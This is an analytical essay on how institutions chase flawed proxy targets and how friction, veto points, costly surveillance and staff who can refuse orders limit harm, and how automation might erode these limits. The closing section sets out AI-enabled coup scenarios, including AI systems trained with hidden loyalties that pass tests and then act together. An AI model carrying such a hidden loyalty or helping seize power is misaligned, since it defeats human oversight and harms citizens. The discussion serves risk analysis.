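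The outcome changes if the person can look at the world at regular intervals and then switch the robot off or give it a new target. If the robot might destroy resources for a tiny gain in its score, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. But suppose that it wastes nothing, so whatever it takes from one attribute goes into another. The person can then target the attributes where a unit of resources currently does the most good. For small changes, any gain in such a target is also a gain in true value. The person has to choose a new target before the robot has gone too far, which requires:

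speed of change × time between reviews < distance over which the target is safe

In the eighty-hour office, the ministry is right to reward the measured task at first, when an extra hour on it adds about twice as much as an extra hour of checking. It should stop when the office spends 40 hours on the measured task. If the office shifts one hour a month, it reaches that point after two years, and a yearly review is enough. If it shifts one hour a day, it passes that point in less than a month and has no checking left after 64 days, long before the first review. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell drew the same lesson for robots, which must not change the world too fast for people to react. This is probably the clearest mathematical support for the argument about speed, and it supports frequent reviews as much as slow institutions.

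If a robot has to leave everything outside its target unchanged, every gain in the target is a real gain. Laws on minimum wages, workplace safety and pollution constrain companies in a similar way, though they set minimum standards rather than holding anything constant.

Some of the theorem's assumptions fit firms and states well. Their targets are incomplete, because no contract or statute can list everything people care about. Their resources are also limited, although a badly run factory can often improve its output for a while without giving up anything. Whether losses can become very large depends on the institution. Law and bankruptcy limit how far most companies can deplete what their targets omit, but a government can change the law, and some governments have caused famines.

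The assumption of a robot that never stops fits institutions poorly, because most pursue their objectives only loosely, and a state has no single person behind it with consistent wishes. The theorem therefore identifies conditions that protect the people institutions serve, rather than predicting that institutions will ruin them. Automation could weaken at least one of these conditions by making institutions pursue their targets more thoroughly.

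The assumption that the target stays fixed is the easiest to reject, since boards and legislatures revise targets. But revision helps only if the principal can see what is happening and the agent doesn't interfere, and neither condition held at Wells Fargo.

### Wells Fargo's sales targets

From at least 2000 until 2016, Wells Fargo told investors how many of its products the average household held, as proof that the bank was meeting its customers' needs. The bank admitted the history of this figure in a statement of facts attached to the Department of Justice's 2020 *Wells Fargo Deferred Prosecution Agreement*. The pay of some executives depended partly on the figure. Managers of the retail division raised their sales plans nearly every year until 2013, and by about 2010 people in various parts of the division thought the plans were far too high to meet with products that customers wanted.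 Many employees believed they could lose their jobs if they missed their goals, and thousands of them opened accounts without customers' consent or sold people products they would never use.

Employees also found ways around the bank's checks. A new account counted only if it had money in it, so they moved money in from the customer's other accounts. A bill-payment service counted only after a payment, so they encouraged customers to make a token one. Some employees changed customers' phone numbers and email addresses so that the bank's satisfaction surveys wouldn't reach them. Managers then set the next year's goals by adding to totals that included the false accounts, which made the pressure worse.

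In September 2016 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consent Order* (2016) gave the first official count. It used Wells Fargo's own analysis of May 2011 to July 2015, which found 1,534,280 deposit accounts and 565,443 credit-card accounts that customers may not have authorised. The bank neither admitted nor denied the bureau's findings. A year later Wells Fargo (2017) extended the analysis to January 2009 to September 2016 and found about 3.5 million potentially unauthorised accounts among more than 165 million, or roughly one in fifty. This count relied on how customers used their accounts, so it probably includes some they had wanted. In the 2020 agreement the bank admitted to opening millions of unauthorised or fraudulent accounts and products between 2002 and 2016, though the agreement gives no exact total.

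The target also hurt the bank's owners. The accounts in the 2016 count had produced only about $2.4 million in fees. The bank paid $185 million to settle with Los Angeles and two federal regulators that year, and $3 billion to settle further investigations in 2020, according to the Department of Justice's *Wells Fargo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion*. Its market value fell by about $7.8 billion after the first settlement, although the inflated figure may have created some of the lost value. Products per household was a proxy for profit, which was itself a proxy for value to customers, and by the end it was a poor guide to either.

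Employees opened the accounts by hand, so none of this required automation. They could refuse, and many complained, but that did not prevent it. Some regional managers objected to the plans, and an internal investigator wrote in 2004 of a "growing plague". The bank dismissed more than 5,300 people between 2011 and 2016, nearly all of them from the branches. It dropped the sales goals only in 2016, fourteen years after it first dismissed a group of employees for gaming them and three years after a newspaper exposed the practice (Los Angeles Times, *Wells Fargo’s estimate for unauthorized accounts jumps 67%, to 3.5 million*, 2017).

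Managers could have improved the figure earlier. In 2015 they began to develop a version that counted only products in use, and found that up to a tenth of the products in the published figure had been idle for a year. They never released the new version, partly because they feared that investors would ask about past sales. Managers had also played down the problem to the board, and some gave the federal bank regulator misleading information. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's solution has to exclude this kind of interference.

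### Christiano's forecast about easily measured goals

In *What failure looks like*, the AI safety researcher Christiano (2019) predicted that AI would spread this kind of failure through society. He argued that trial and error works well when someone can measure the result soon afterwards. Software can try thousands of messages and learn which ones persuade Bob to vote for Alice. It can't learn in the same way whether Alice would help create the society Bob wants, because nobody can measure that soon enough. Similarly, a police chief can measure a fall in reported crime more easily than a fall in crime itself.

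Machine learning, in which software learns from data, makes trial and error far more powerful. Christiano therefore expected society to become very good at reaching easily measured goals and to improve much more slowly at reaching other goals. Companies would still raise profits and governments would still improve their statistics, but those profits and statistics would reflect people's interests less and less. He expected a gradual decline, possibly with no moment when everyone agreed that something had gone wrong.

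*Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the forecast depends on the claim that the gap between easy and hard goals is much wider for machine learning than for people and their institutions. If the gap were the same, AI would speed up both kinds of work equally. The critic raised three objections to the forecast but considered none decisive. The claim may have weakened since 2019. Language models can now read every complaint letter an office receives and sort them by cause, so a ministry could count some things it used to ignore. Those counts would still be proxies, but a wider set of proxies leaves less out.

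Another reply is that institutions revise bad targets and markets punish some failures. The Wells Fargo case partly supports this. The bank's owners lost money, its chief executive resigned, and its branch staff no longer have product sales goals. But customers can punish only what they notice, and many didn't know about the accounts opened in their names. Public bodies avoid much of this pressure because a claimant who disputes an overpayment can't switch to a rival benefits office. If politicians judge agencies by their figures, the agency with the best figures may do better than one that treats people correctly. Competition might also speed up the pursuit of a bad target if rival firms automate it.

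Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) give a newer version of Christiano's argument in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls quickly as computing improves, but the cost of verifying the result falls slowly because it takes human time. They predict that a growing share of work will be cheap to produce and too expensive to check. Firms would use it anyway, because they would keep the gains while others bore part of the losses. They also warn that using one AI system to check another can create false confidence if both have the same blind spots. These are predictions from a model, and Catalini, Hui and Wu think heavy investment in verification could prevent the outcome.

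The amount of checking doesn't always have to grow with output. If a tenth of the benefits office's letters are wrong, an inspector who telephones the employers behind 200 randomly chosen letters will usually estimate the share of wrong letters at between 6 and 14 per cent. The estimate is about equally accurate whether the office has sent 2,000 letters or 200,000. The ministry can learn from this sample that its target has gone wrong, but the sample won't identify most of the people who received a wrong letter.

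## Costs, procedures and veto points that limit what institutions do

In the eighty-hour office, friction determined how far the manager shifted staff to the task that earned credit. Real institutions face friction when they coordinate their own people, when they need someone's consent, and when they have to make outsiders comply. Automation affects these three kinds of friction differently, and the evidence that they have protected anyone is much stronger for some than for others.

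### What stops a firm from growing

In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) asked why one big firm doesn't carry out all production. Buying on a market costs more than the price of the goods, because someone has to find out the prices and negotiate a contract for each purchase. A firm avoids much of this extra cost by hiring people who agree to follow directions within limits. But as the firm grows, each extra transaction costs more to organise, and managers make more mistakes about where to put people and materials. The firm stops growing when organising one more transaction costs as much as leaving it to the market or to another firm.

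Coase expected the telephone and the telegraph to enlarge firms, because they made it cheaper to manage people at a distance. He added in a footnote that the telephone also makes it cheaper to buy from outsiders, and that firms would shrink if this saving were larger. The same uncertainty applies to AI agents, which could enlarge firms by supervising staff or shrink them by comparing suppliers and drafting contracts.

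Part of the cost of size comes from information that gets lost between layers of management. Canbäck (1997), in *Managerial Diseconomies of Scale*, a survey of research on the limits to firm size, describes a model of this loss that the economist Oliver Williamson published in 1967. One manager can understand only so much, so a growing firm has to add layers, and each layer distorts what passes through it. In a simple version, each layer carries out a fraction α of what the layer above intended:

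share of the top's intention that reaches the bottom = α^(number of layers − 1)

Suppose each layer of management passes on 90% of what the head of the firm wants (α = 0.9). A worker costs $60 a day and would produce $100 a day if he did exactly what the head wanted. With five layers he produces about $66, but with six he produces $59, less than he costs. If each manager directs five people, the firm stops growing at 625 workers. Williamson applied his fuller model to data on 500 of the largest American firms and estimated that the best number of layers was between four and seven. If automation raised α to 0.99, a worker in the fifty-first layer would still cover his cost, and the firm would run out of people to hire long before it had that many layers.

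In *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015) dropped Williamson's assumption that the quality of communication stays constant, and used a simulation to argue that every hierarchy eventually becomes uncontrollable. This is a conjecture, and plenty of old hierarchies still seem to function. The economists Calvo and Wellisz had earlier shown that loss of control sets no limit on a firm's size if employees can't tell when someone is monitoring them. Software that logs everything an employee does comes close to meeting that condition, so automation might raise the limit on firm size without replacing any staff.

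Outsiders may not benefit from this kind of friction. It keeps a firm with a bad objective smaller than it would otherwise be, but information also gets lost on its way up the hierarchy. The consequences of size that Canbäck lists include failed projects that continue and units that manipulate information. At Wells Fargo, for example, managers played down the false accounts to the board.

### Workers who share one aim

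In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2019) argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human mental work, could remove most of the limit that Coase described. Size is an advantage in many industries, but the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number, so companies stop growing. Wei Dai attributed much of this cost to people wanting different things, which leads them to hide information, bargain over it and need auditing. If every worker were an AI that tried to do what the chief executive wanted, they could trust the information they got from each other. He saw no efficiency reason why copies of one AGI shouldn't run a whole economy. He thought some countries might put all their productive resources under one AGI, perhaps loyal to a supreme leader, and outcompete countries that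 refused.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that workers with the same aim still have to communicate. In large companies, he had struggled to understand the company's plan because it was so big and complex, but he had not found that he wanted something different from his employer. Wei Dai answered that each division could run much like a separate firm, with the chief executive stepping in only on the rare occasions when joint action would help. Shah came to think that conflicts of interest are a bigger obstacle to coordination than communication is, but he still expected competition law and voters' fear of concentrated power to restrain companies. He worried more about governments that no longer depended on voters. Wei Dai still had some doubts, because the economist Robin Hanson had told him that people with perfectly matched values can still coordinate badly.

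Recent experiments support Shah's first point, at least for current systems. *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) split the data for 30 algorithmic tasks among copies of the same language model, which had to exchange messages to find the answer. With one of the three models tested, the success rate of two copies was 15 to 49 per cent lower than that of a single copy with all the data. With fifty copies, it was 80 to 100 per cent lower on the harder tasks. The copies often gathered most of the information they needed but failed to combine it. Nobody had given them conflicting interests, so differences in values can't explain the loss.

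The performance that AI models lose when they have to coordinate will probably shrink. In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models on tasks that one copy could usually do with all the facts, but split the facts between two copies. Across 11 models, the weakest succeeded about half as often in pairs as alone, and the loss shrank steadily as models became more capable. Instructing the models to avoid unsupported claims, ask their partner for missing facts, combine both views and recheck the answer removed a substantial part of the loss.

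The benefit of using a team of agents also depends on the work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams in 260 configurations, with the same computing budget for each. Teams did up to 80.8 per cent better on financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, and up to 70 per cent worse on planning tasks where each step depends on the one before. The paper's measure of how far errors multiplied was 17.2 when agents worked independently and 4.4 when a coordinator checked their work before combining it. Companies that build AI organisations (several AI agents with different roles working together towards one goal) therefore have a commercial reason to keep a checking layer, though it would be there to catch errors that hurt the company.

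*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026) varied the number of agents writing a web application from 1 to 32. Each agent processed the least text when there were about eight, but the total kept rising as agents were added. The study measured text per agent, not per finished application, so it can't establish the best team size. Like the other experiments, though, it shows that adding copies takes extra resources, even when every copy has the same aim. Wei Dai was discussing much more capable systems, so none of these results refutes him.

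### Separated powers and veto players

Constitutional procedure is slow on purpose, whereas nobody designed the loss of information between layers of management. In *Federalist* No. 51 (1788), James Madison explained part of the design of the US Constitution, arguing that a government must first be able to control the governed and must then control itself. He saw elections as the main safeguard but wanted others in case they failed. Each branch should therefore have both the legal means and the personal motives to resist the others: "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." Since the legislature tends to dominate in a republic, he also wanted to divide it into two houses chosen in different ways. The scheme needs officials to defend the powers of their own office, but it doesn't need them to be virtuous. One institution's imperfect objective then limits another's.

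The political scientist George Tsebelis turned this idea into a general theory in *Veto Players* (2002). He uses "veto player" to mean anyone who can block a change of policy, such as a party in a coalition government. Suppose a tax rate is 40 per cent, and each party would accept any new rate closer to the one it prefers.

| Party | Preferred rate | Rates it would accept instead of 40 |
|---|---|---|
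| A | 20 | between 0 and 40 |
| B | 30 | between 20 and 40 |
| C | 38 | between 36 and 40 |
| D | 50 | between 40 and 60 |

If A and B govern together, they can agree on any rate between 20 and 40 per cent. If C joins them, they can agree only on rates between 36 and 40, and if D joins as well, the rate cannot change. The number of parties matters less than how far apart their preferred rates are. Adding a party that wanted 25 per cent to A and B would make no difference, because it would accept anything from 10 to 40.

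In 1999 Tsebelis tested his veto player theory on laws about working time and working conditions in fifteen West European countries between 1981 and 1991. As he had predicted, governments whose parties were further apart ideologically passed fewer significant laws. The theory predicts how far policy can move, but not whether the change would be an improvement.

Automation doesn't change what veto players want. A parliament whose staff draft bills with AI still needs the same votes, though better drafting might help the parties find the few points on which they agree. But automation could weaken a legally required check by leaving less time for each decision. A judge who receives 16 applications for search warrants in an eight-hour day can spend half an hour on each. If the police use software to write 480 applications, she has one minute for each, unless the court gets more judges or its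 own software.

Some veto points also depend on cost. A minister who wants 5,000 new inspectors usually has to ask the legislature for the money, and the legislature can refuse. If software could do the same work, the minister might pay for it from an existing budget without a vote, even though the legislature's power over spending had not changed.

### Slow civil services as a source of stability

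Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, argue that some of what people dislike about bureaucracies, such as their slow response to new laws, is partly a benefit. They say public bureaucracies exist both to carry out legislation faithfully and to provide stewardship, which means keeping the state working in the long term. Following the philosopher Joseph Heath, they argue that a rigid civil service keeps daily services running, plans beyond the next election and corrects governments that change direction too sharply.

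Schmitz and Bryson attribute some of this stability to officials' different moral outlooks, which lead them to notice different problems and correct one another. Replacing many officials with one AI system removes that variety, and Schmitz and Bryson think it may make an office less able to resist extreme policies, even ones that a government has adopted lawfully. They don't consider this inevitable. They would keep clear lines of human responsibility, make sure staff can verify the system's work, and use AI only where it harms neither of the two purposes. Under those conditions, they expect AI to make bureaucracies easier to inspect.

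Their argument is philosophical and does not measure how much stability rigidity provides. It also treats friction and inertia together, although software can remove friction and leave inertia in place, as in the benefits office. Relying on rigidity is also a problem for democracy, because a civil service that is slow to obey an extremist minister is slow to obey a reformer too, and unelected officials would be deciding which ministers were extremists and which were reformers.

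### The hourly cost of surveillance

In 2012 the US Supreme Court decided *United States v. Jones*, a case in which agents had tracked a suspect's car for four weeks with a GPS device. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Following someone for a month took so many officers that the police seldom did it.

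*Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (2014), by Kevin Bankston and Ashkan Soltani, estimates that a covert pursuit with five cars costs police about $275 an hour. A GPS device costs about $10 an hour over one day, $1.43 over a week and $0.36 over 28 days, because most of the expense is installation. Location data from a phone company could cost as little as $0.04 an hour over a month. At these prices, a police force with $10 million a year could follow 4 people around the clock by car, about 3,200 with GPS devices, or more than 28,000 through their phones. Bankston and Soltani proposed a rough rule that a new method probably violates people's reasonable expectation of privacy, and should require a warrant, if it costs a tenth as much as the old one or less.

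Their figures cover the collection of data, but someone also has to interpret it. A detective who receives 3,200 sets of movements can't read them all. Facial recognition and language models reduce this work, which until recently still protected most people whose data the police could obtain cheaply.

When cost no longer limits what an institution does, courts can impose a procedure that does. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of a person's past location data from a phone company. One of Chief Justice John Roberts's reasons was that such tracking is cheap. The warrant requirement slows each request, but it came many years after the police began using the data.

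High costs don't protect people from surveillance by a state that is willing to pay for it. In 1989 the East German secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff, roughly one for every 180 inhabitants, and many more informers. But this was a heavy burden for a poor country. Cheap surveillance makes monitoring on this scale possible for governments that couldn't afford so many staff, or whose citizens wouldn't take the jobs.

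### Laws written for imperfect enforcement

Legislatures often set penalties assuming that the police will catch few offenders. Suppose a driver breaks the speed limit 200 times a year, the police catch one offence in a thousand, and the fine is $150. He pays $30 a year on average. If cameras caught every offence, he would pay $30,000 under the same law. Legal scholars call this *perfect enforcement*. Woodrow Hartzog and colleagues argued in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (2015) that governments should deliberately keep some inefficiency when they automate, because lawmakers had counted on leniency and discretion. Jonathan Zittrain had argued in *The Future of the Internet* (2008) that being able to disobey also protects people against bad laws.

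Even a simple law leaves choices to whoever automates it. In an experiment that some of the same scholars published in 2013, 52 programmers each wrote software to issue speeding tickets, using one car's recorded speeds on a commute of about an hour. Some programs issued no tickets, and others issued one for every reading above the limit.

But imperfect enforcement also harms people. A 2010 Cochrane review of speed cameras found that fatal and serious crashes near the cameras fell by between 11 and 44 per cent in the studies that measured them. A legislature can lower the fine when detection improves. And when police catch only a few offenders, they choose whom to stop, so the leniency may not reach everyone. The case for keeping enforcement costly seems strongest where the law itself is unjust, or where the offence is a form of political opposition.

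### Facial recognition and protest in China

The economist Martin Beraja, with Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, studied a case of this last kind in *AI-tocracy* (2023). They combined news reports of protests and other unrest across China with data on facial-recognition firms and government contracts. *Artificial Intelligence and Governments* (Beraja, 2023) describes similar data on 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition firms and almost three million government contracts, including 10,677 under which the police and other public-security bodies bought AI.

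They found that local public-security bodies bought more facial recognition after unrest in their area. It was harder to find out whether the purchases reduced protest. Police buy the technology where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as if cameras caused protests. The researchers therefore used the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest and which the police can't influence. Favourable weather increased unrest less in places where public-security bodies had bought more AI, which suggests that the technology did suppress protest.

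Places that bought more AI may have differed in other ways that made protest harder, although the researchers allowed for several of these. Police forces also bought cameras along with the software, so the effect may come from the whole system rather than the software alone. News reports omit some protests, particularly where officials censor the news. Still, the study is unusually direct evidence that cheaper enforcement can strengthen a state against its critics. It didn't measure whether officials then treated people worse, as the friction argument predicts they would.

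### Has friction limited harm?

The best-known evidence in favour comes from *Weapons of the Weak* (1985), for which the political scientist James C. Scott lived in a Malaysian rice-growing village where farmers owed an Islamic tithe on their harvest. The farmers never protested publicly, but they under-reported their land and crops and handed over grain that was wet or mixed with straw. The authorities got much less than they were owed, because collecting it all would have required an honest inspector in every field.

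Scott gave a larger example in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). Between 1973 and 1976, the Tanzanian government moved at least five million people into planned villages, often by force and often to worse land. Many farmers fled, stalled or traded illegally. Scott thought that this resistance, together with the state's weakness and its reluctance to use Stalin's methods, made the scheme far less destructive in practice than on paper. His account supports the friction claim, but it gives at least two explanations for the reduced harm. A government unwilling to kill farmers would probably do less harm even with perfect records. Landlords and smugglers can also use the same methods of resistance as poor farmers.

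States without computers have also killed on an enormous scale. The organisers of the 1994 Rwandan genocide needed many thousands of people to kill their neighbours, often with machetes. They found enough people to kill at least half a million in about a hundred days. The need for so much labour, and for some form of consent from those who did it, was not enough to stop the genocide.

The government's slowness seems to have killed people in China's famine of 1959 to 1961. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine* (Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared, 2015) found that rural death rates were higher in regions that produced more food per person. The paper cites estimates of between 16.5 and 45 million deaths. It explains the regional pattern by the fact that the government set grain quotas from expected harvests, took a larger share from productive regions, and couldn't adjust when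 the harvest failed. A government with faster information could have left more grain in those villages, if it had wanted to.

Veto points have a mixed record as well. The US House of Representatives passed bills against lynching in 1922, 1937 and 1940, and each time southern senators used the Senate's procedures to block them. Congress did not make lynching a federal crime until 2022. In *Federalist* No. 73, Alexander Hamilton defended the president's veto by arguing that stopping some bad laws was worth losing a few good ones. His argument relies on a guess that vetoes prevent more harm than they cause, and it assumes that existing law is tolerable, which Black Americans in the South had little reason to believe.

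Mass killing might still be a special case. A 2003 study by Barbara Harff compared 126 internal wars and regime collapses that began between 1955 and 1997, 35 of which led to genocide or political mass murder. Autocratic governments were about three and a half times as likely as others to commit such killings. This fits Madison's case for veto points better than a general faith in slowness, since autocracies have few effective veto points but often have a lot of paperwork. However, democracies also have elections, newspapers and opposition parties, so Harff's comparison can't isolate the effect of veto points.

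This evidence makes it plausible that independent veto points and the cost of policing dissent limit harm. The case is weak for coordination costs and for slow administration in general, which hide abuses and delay remedies at least as readily as they prevent harm.

A better test would change one kind of friction while keeping the law, the objective and the appeals system the same. Suppose a country's regional benefits offices installed the same software in different years for a reason unrelated to their conduct, such as when an old contract expired. Researchers could compare the number of wrong demands per claimant, and how long each lasted, before and after installation. They would also need to count the benefits of speed, such as arrears paid to claimants sooner. If harm rose everywhere and then fell in offices that restored the telephone call to the employer, that would strongly support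 the friction claim. If it rose only in offices that automated demands but left refunds on paper, the cause would be uneven automation. Even such a study would reveal little about rare catastrophes, because a few dozen offices would probably not have one in ten years.

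## Staff who can refuse, and the machines that replace them

An institution that works through people needs their cooperation, which they can withhold. Officials can refuse an order, apply it leniently, resign, strike or talk to a newspaper. These methods need very different numbers of people, so a smaller workforce weakens some of them much more than others.

A single official or jury with some discretion can quietly show leniency. In the eighteenth century, English law imposed the death penalty for stealing goods worth 40 shillings from a house, and juries often valued the goods at 39 shillings whatever they were worth. This practice, which the jurist William Blackstone called "pious perjury", saved many thieves from the gallows long before Parliament changed the law. But leniency depends on whom the official favours. Registrars in the American South used the same kind of discretion to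 fail Black citizens on voter literacy tests and pass white citizens.

People who resign can delay an order, though someone else often carries it out. In October 1973 President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the special prosecutor investigating Watergate. Richardson resigned, his deputy also refused, and the next official in line dismissed the prosecutor that evening. But the refusals added to a public outcry, and the government appointed a new special prosecutor within two weeks.

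A strike needs many people to take part. In March 1920 the German official Wolfgang Kapp seized Berlin with the help of mutinous troops. Workers responded with a general strike, many civil servants refused his orders, and the central bank would not pay him without an authorised signature. Kapp had enough soldiers to occupy the ministries but too few people to run them, and he gave up within five days.

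For a leak, one person is enough. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg, a former Defense Department analyst, gave the New York Times a secret official history of the Vietnam War. If each of *n* people who know about a wrong has the same independent chance *p* of reporting it, then:

chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose each of the benefits office's twenty clerks has a 5 per cent chance of reporting a scheme to demand money from people who owe nothing. The chance that at least one reports it is 64 per cent. If software leaves only two people who know, the chance falls to about 10 per cent. These figures assume that each person decides independently, but real colleagues are less independent because they share loyalties and fears. Automation can also help a whistleblower. Ellsberg spent many nights photocopying 7,000 pages, whereas one programmer could copy a record of every demand the software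 has sent.

### Soldiers at South Korea's National Assembly

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and ordered troops to drag lawmakers out of parliament, according to I-CONnect's *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon*. One officer, Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, later testified that he had received such an order and had told the troops following him not to cross the bridge to the parliament. Other soldiers broke into the building but did not clear the chamber. The 190 lawmakers who got inside voted unanimously to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it.

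Yoon argued afterwards that martial law had been too brief to do any harm. The Constitutional Court rejected this argument and removed him from office in April 2025, as the U.S.-Asia Law Institute's *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading* explains. The court attributed the quick vote to the citizens who resisted and to the soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly. Few of those soldiers refused outright, but their slowness gave the lawmakers time to vote.

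The court later found, however, that the national police chief had carried out Yoon's orders although he clearly knew they were unlawful, Newsday reported. In May 1980, soldiers had killed well over a hundred people while suppressing an uprising against martial law in the city of Gwangju. The government depended on human soldiers both times, but by 2024 the country had been a democracy for more than three decades, and every officer knew about Gwangju.

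A government can also replace the person who refuses. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian, who commanded China's 38th Army, refused to lead it against the protesters in Beijing. The authorities court-martialled him, and the army entered the city under other officers and killed civilians.

### Milgram's experiments on obedience

The best-known evidence that people seldom refuse orders comes from the psychologist Stanley Milgram's *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963). An experimenter told 40 men to give a stranger in the next room an electric shock for every wrong answer in a memory test, and to raise the voltage each time. The shocks were fake, but the stranger, an actor, pounded on the wall at 300 volts and soon afterwards stopped answering. If a participant hesitated, the experimenter told him to go on. Twenty-six of the 40 continued to the last switch, at 450 volts. Psychology students Milgram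 had asked beforehand expected about one in a hundred to do so.

Milgram changed the set-up in later experiments, and the results varied greatly. When the experimenter gave his orders by telephone, only about a fifth of participants went to the end. When two supposed fellow participants refused to continue, 4 out of 40 went to the end. But when another person pressed the switch and the participant only did a supporting task, 37 out of 40 went to the end.

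Later researchers have questioned how much these figures prove. The psychologist Gina Perry found in Milgram's archives that the experimenter often departed from his script to press people harder, and that many participants doubted the shocks were real. Jerry Burger repeated part of the experiment in 2009, stopping at 150 volts for ethical reasons. At that point 70 per cent of his participants were ready to go on, compared with 82.5 per cent of Milgram's. So the basic result seems to hold, at least up to 150 volts.

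Staff who can refuse an order offer less protection when the institution can ask someone else. If an order needs the approval of five particular officials, and each has a 35 per cent chance of refusing, it will be carried out about 12 per cent of the time (0.65⁵). If any five people will do, the institution must ask about eight on average to find five who agree. Nixon needed only one official to fire the Watergate special prosecutor, and the third he asked did it.

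Milgram's variations also suggest that automation could make staff less likely to refuse even before it replaces most of them. A clerk who used to decide on a demand may end up maintaining the list of addresses, which is closer to the supporting task in Milgram's experiments than to pressing the switch. She also has fewer colleagues whose refusal might encourage her to refuse. But a manager who orders software to do something improper is no longer one of many people following orders, so an investigator will find it easier to identify who was responsible.

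### The argument of *Gradual Disempowerment*

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the point from single orders to whole societies. It argues that economies and states broadly give people what they want for two reasons. The first is that people deliberately steer them by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The second is that economies and states can't run without human labour and thought, so they have to keep people alive, educated and reasonably cooperative. Kulveit and colleagues think we underrate the second reason because nobody has seen a society where it didn't apply.

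Farmers, drivers and baristas supply a cup of coffee because they want wages, and customers can buy it because they earn wages too. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 per cent of the economy, and about 60 per cent of output pays for labour. If AI did most of the work, that money would no longer go mainly to workers, and firms would have less reason to produce what workers want. People might still grow richer for a time through shares or public payments, even as their influence over what the economy produces declined.

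States depend on their people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues base this partly on Charles Tilly's account, described earlier, of kings who had to bargain for revenue. They also point to *rentier states*, which live largely on income such as oil revenue and so have less need to listen to their citizens. Even a dictator needs people to staff his security forces. He can't treat them or their families too badly, and they may refuse some orders. AI could collect the revenue, watch the population and eventually replace many of the soldiers.

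Kulveit and colleagues argue that if governments taxed the profits of AI to give everyone an income, citizens would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Similarly, they argue that ideologies that ruined their followers have tended to die out with them, but an ideology that AI systems spread among themselves could survive without human followers. People's influence could decline even if no AI system tried to gain power and each did what its owner asked. In the worst case, people could lose the means to feed themselves. Kulveit and colleagues say that no one has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent this.

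In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Carvalho (2025) makes a related argument but is more worried about other people than about AI. He writes that owners of capital and their workers have needed each other throughout history. Once AI and robots can do the work, a rich elite would gain little from public education or a basic income and might try to undo twentieth-century reforms. He presents this as an extreme outcome, not a forecast. He adds that people who expect to lose to machines may stop learning difficult skills, which would make them easier to replace.

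### Does dependence protect people?

History only partly supports the claim that rulers look after the people they need. American slave owners depended heavily on enslaved workers but treated them brutally. After the Black Death killed a third or more of Europe's population, labour was scarce everywhere. Serfdom declined in England, but landlords in much of eastern Europe later tightened it. Being needed seems to help people who can leave, organise or vote, but it can give an employer more reason to coerce those who can't. The historian Agustina Paglayan's research, which Kulveit and colleagues cite, also supports the claim only in part, because she found that governments often expanded primary schools after civil wars to teach obedience.

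Researchers also dispute whether oil makes countries less democratic. Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries which relied on oil exports tended to be less democratic. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo compared countries with their own pasts and found no sign that growing oil income had made them more authoritarian. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one. If the oil evidence is a guide to AI, it suggests that countries with strong institutions before automation may keep them.

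Pensioners are perhaps the best counterexample to the idea that explicit control, such as voting, depends on economic usefulness. They do little paid work and no military service, yet rich democracies spend more on them than on almost any other group, because they vote and because younger people expect to grow old. Still, pensioners are a minority living among workers who pay taxes and could strike on their behalf, so their position may not show what an economically useless majority could keep.

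One reader on LessWrong wanted *Gradual Disempowerment* to offer more concrete scenarios and more support for its factual claims. The criticism seems fair, since the argument would be easier to test if it specified, for example, how far the share of tax revenue from wages would have to fall before governments began to take less notice of voters. Companies also bought political influence long before AI, so a future loss of public influence might have other causes. These objections don't refute the weaker claim that people who lose their economic importance also lose one means of defending their rights. Whether their other means would be enough is unknown, because there has never been a time when most adults were economically unnecessary.

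### Coups with few supporters

Anyone who wants to seize power suddenly today also needs soldiers to use force and officials to keep the country running, and many of them may refuse, as Kapp discovered. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this limit. If AI systems could do the work of both soldiers and officials, a head of state, a general or the head of an AI company could attempt a coup with a handful of helpers.

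They identify three routes. A leader could openly have AI systems built to obey him personally, perhaps on the pretext of an emergency, and put them into the armed forces. Someone inside an AI company could train its systems to have a secret loyalty. These systems would pass ordinary tests, spread through government and then act together. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan, hack and persuade far better than its opponents. Their suggested safeguards include training AI to obey the law, searching for hidden loyalties and giving several independent groups access to the best systems.

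Even without AI, coup plotters don't need the support of a whole army. Naunihal Singh argued in *Seizing Power* (2014) that a coup succeeds when its leaders convince other soldiers that it is bound to succeed, since most soldiers would rather join the winners than start a civil war. A few units and a radio station can be enough. AI may therefore help plotters less in seizing power than in holding it afterwards. It could keep ministries running through a general strike and suppress protests that human soldiers might have joined.

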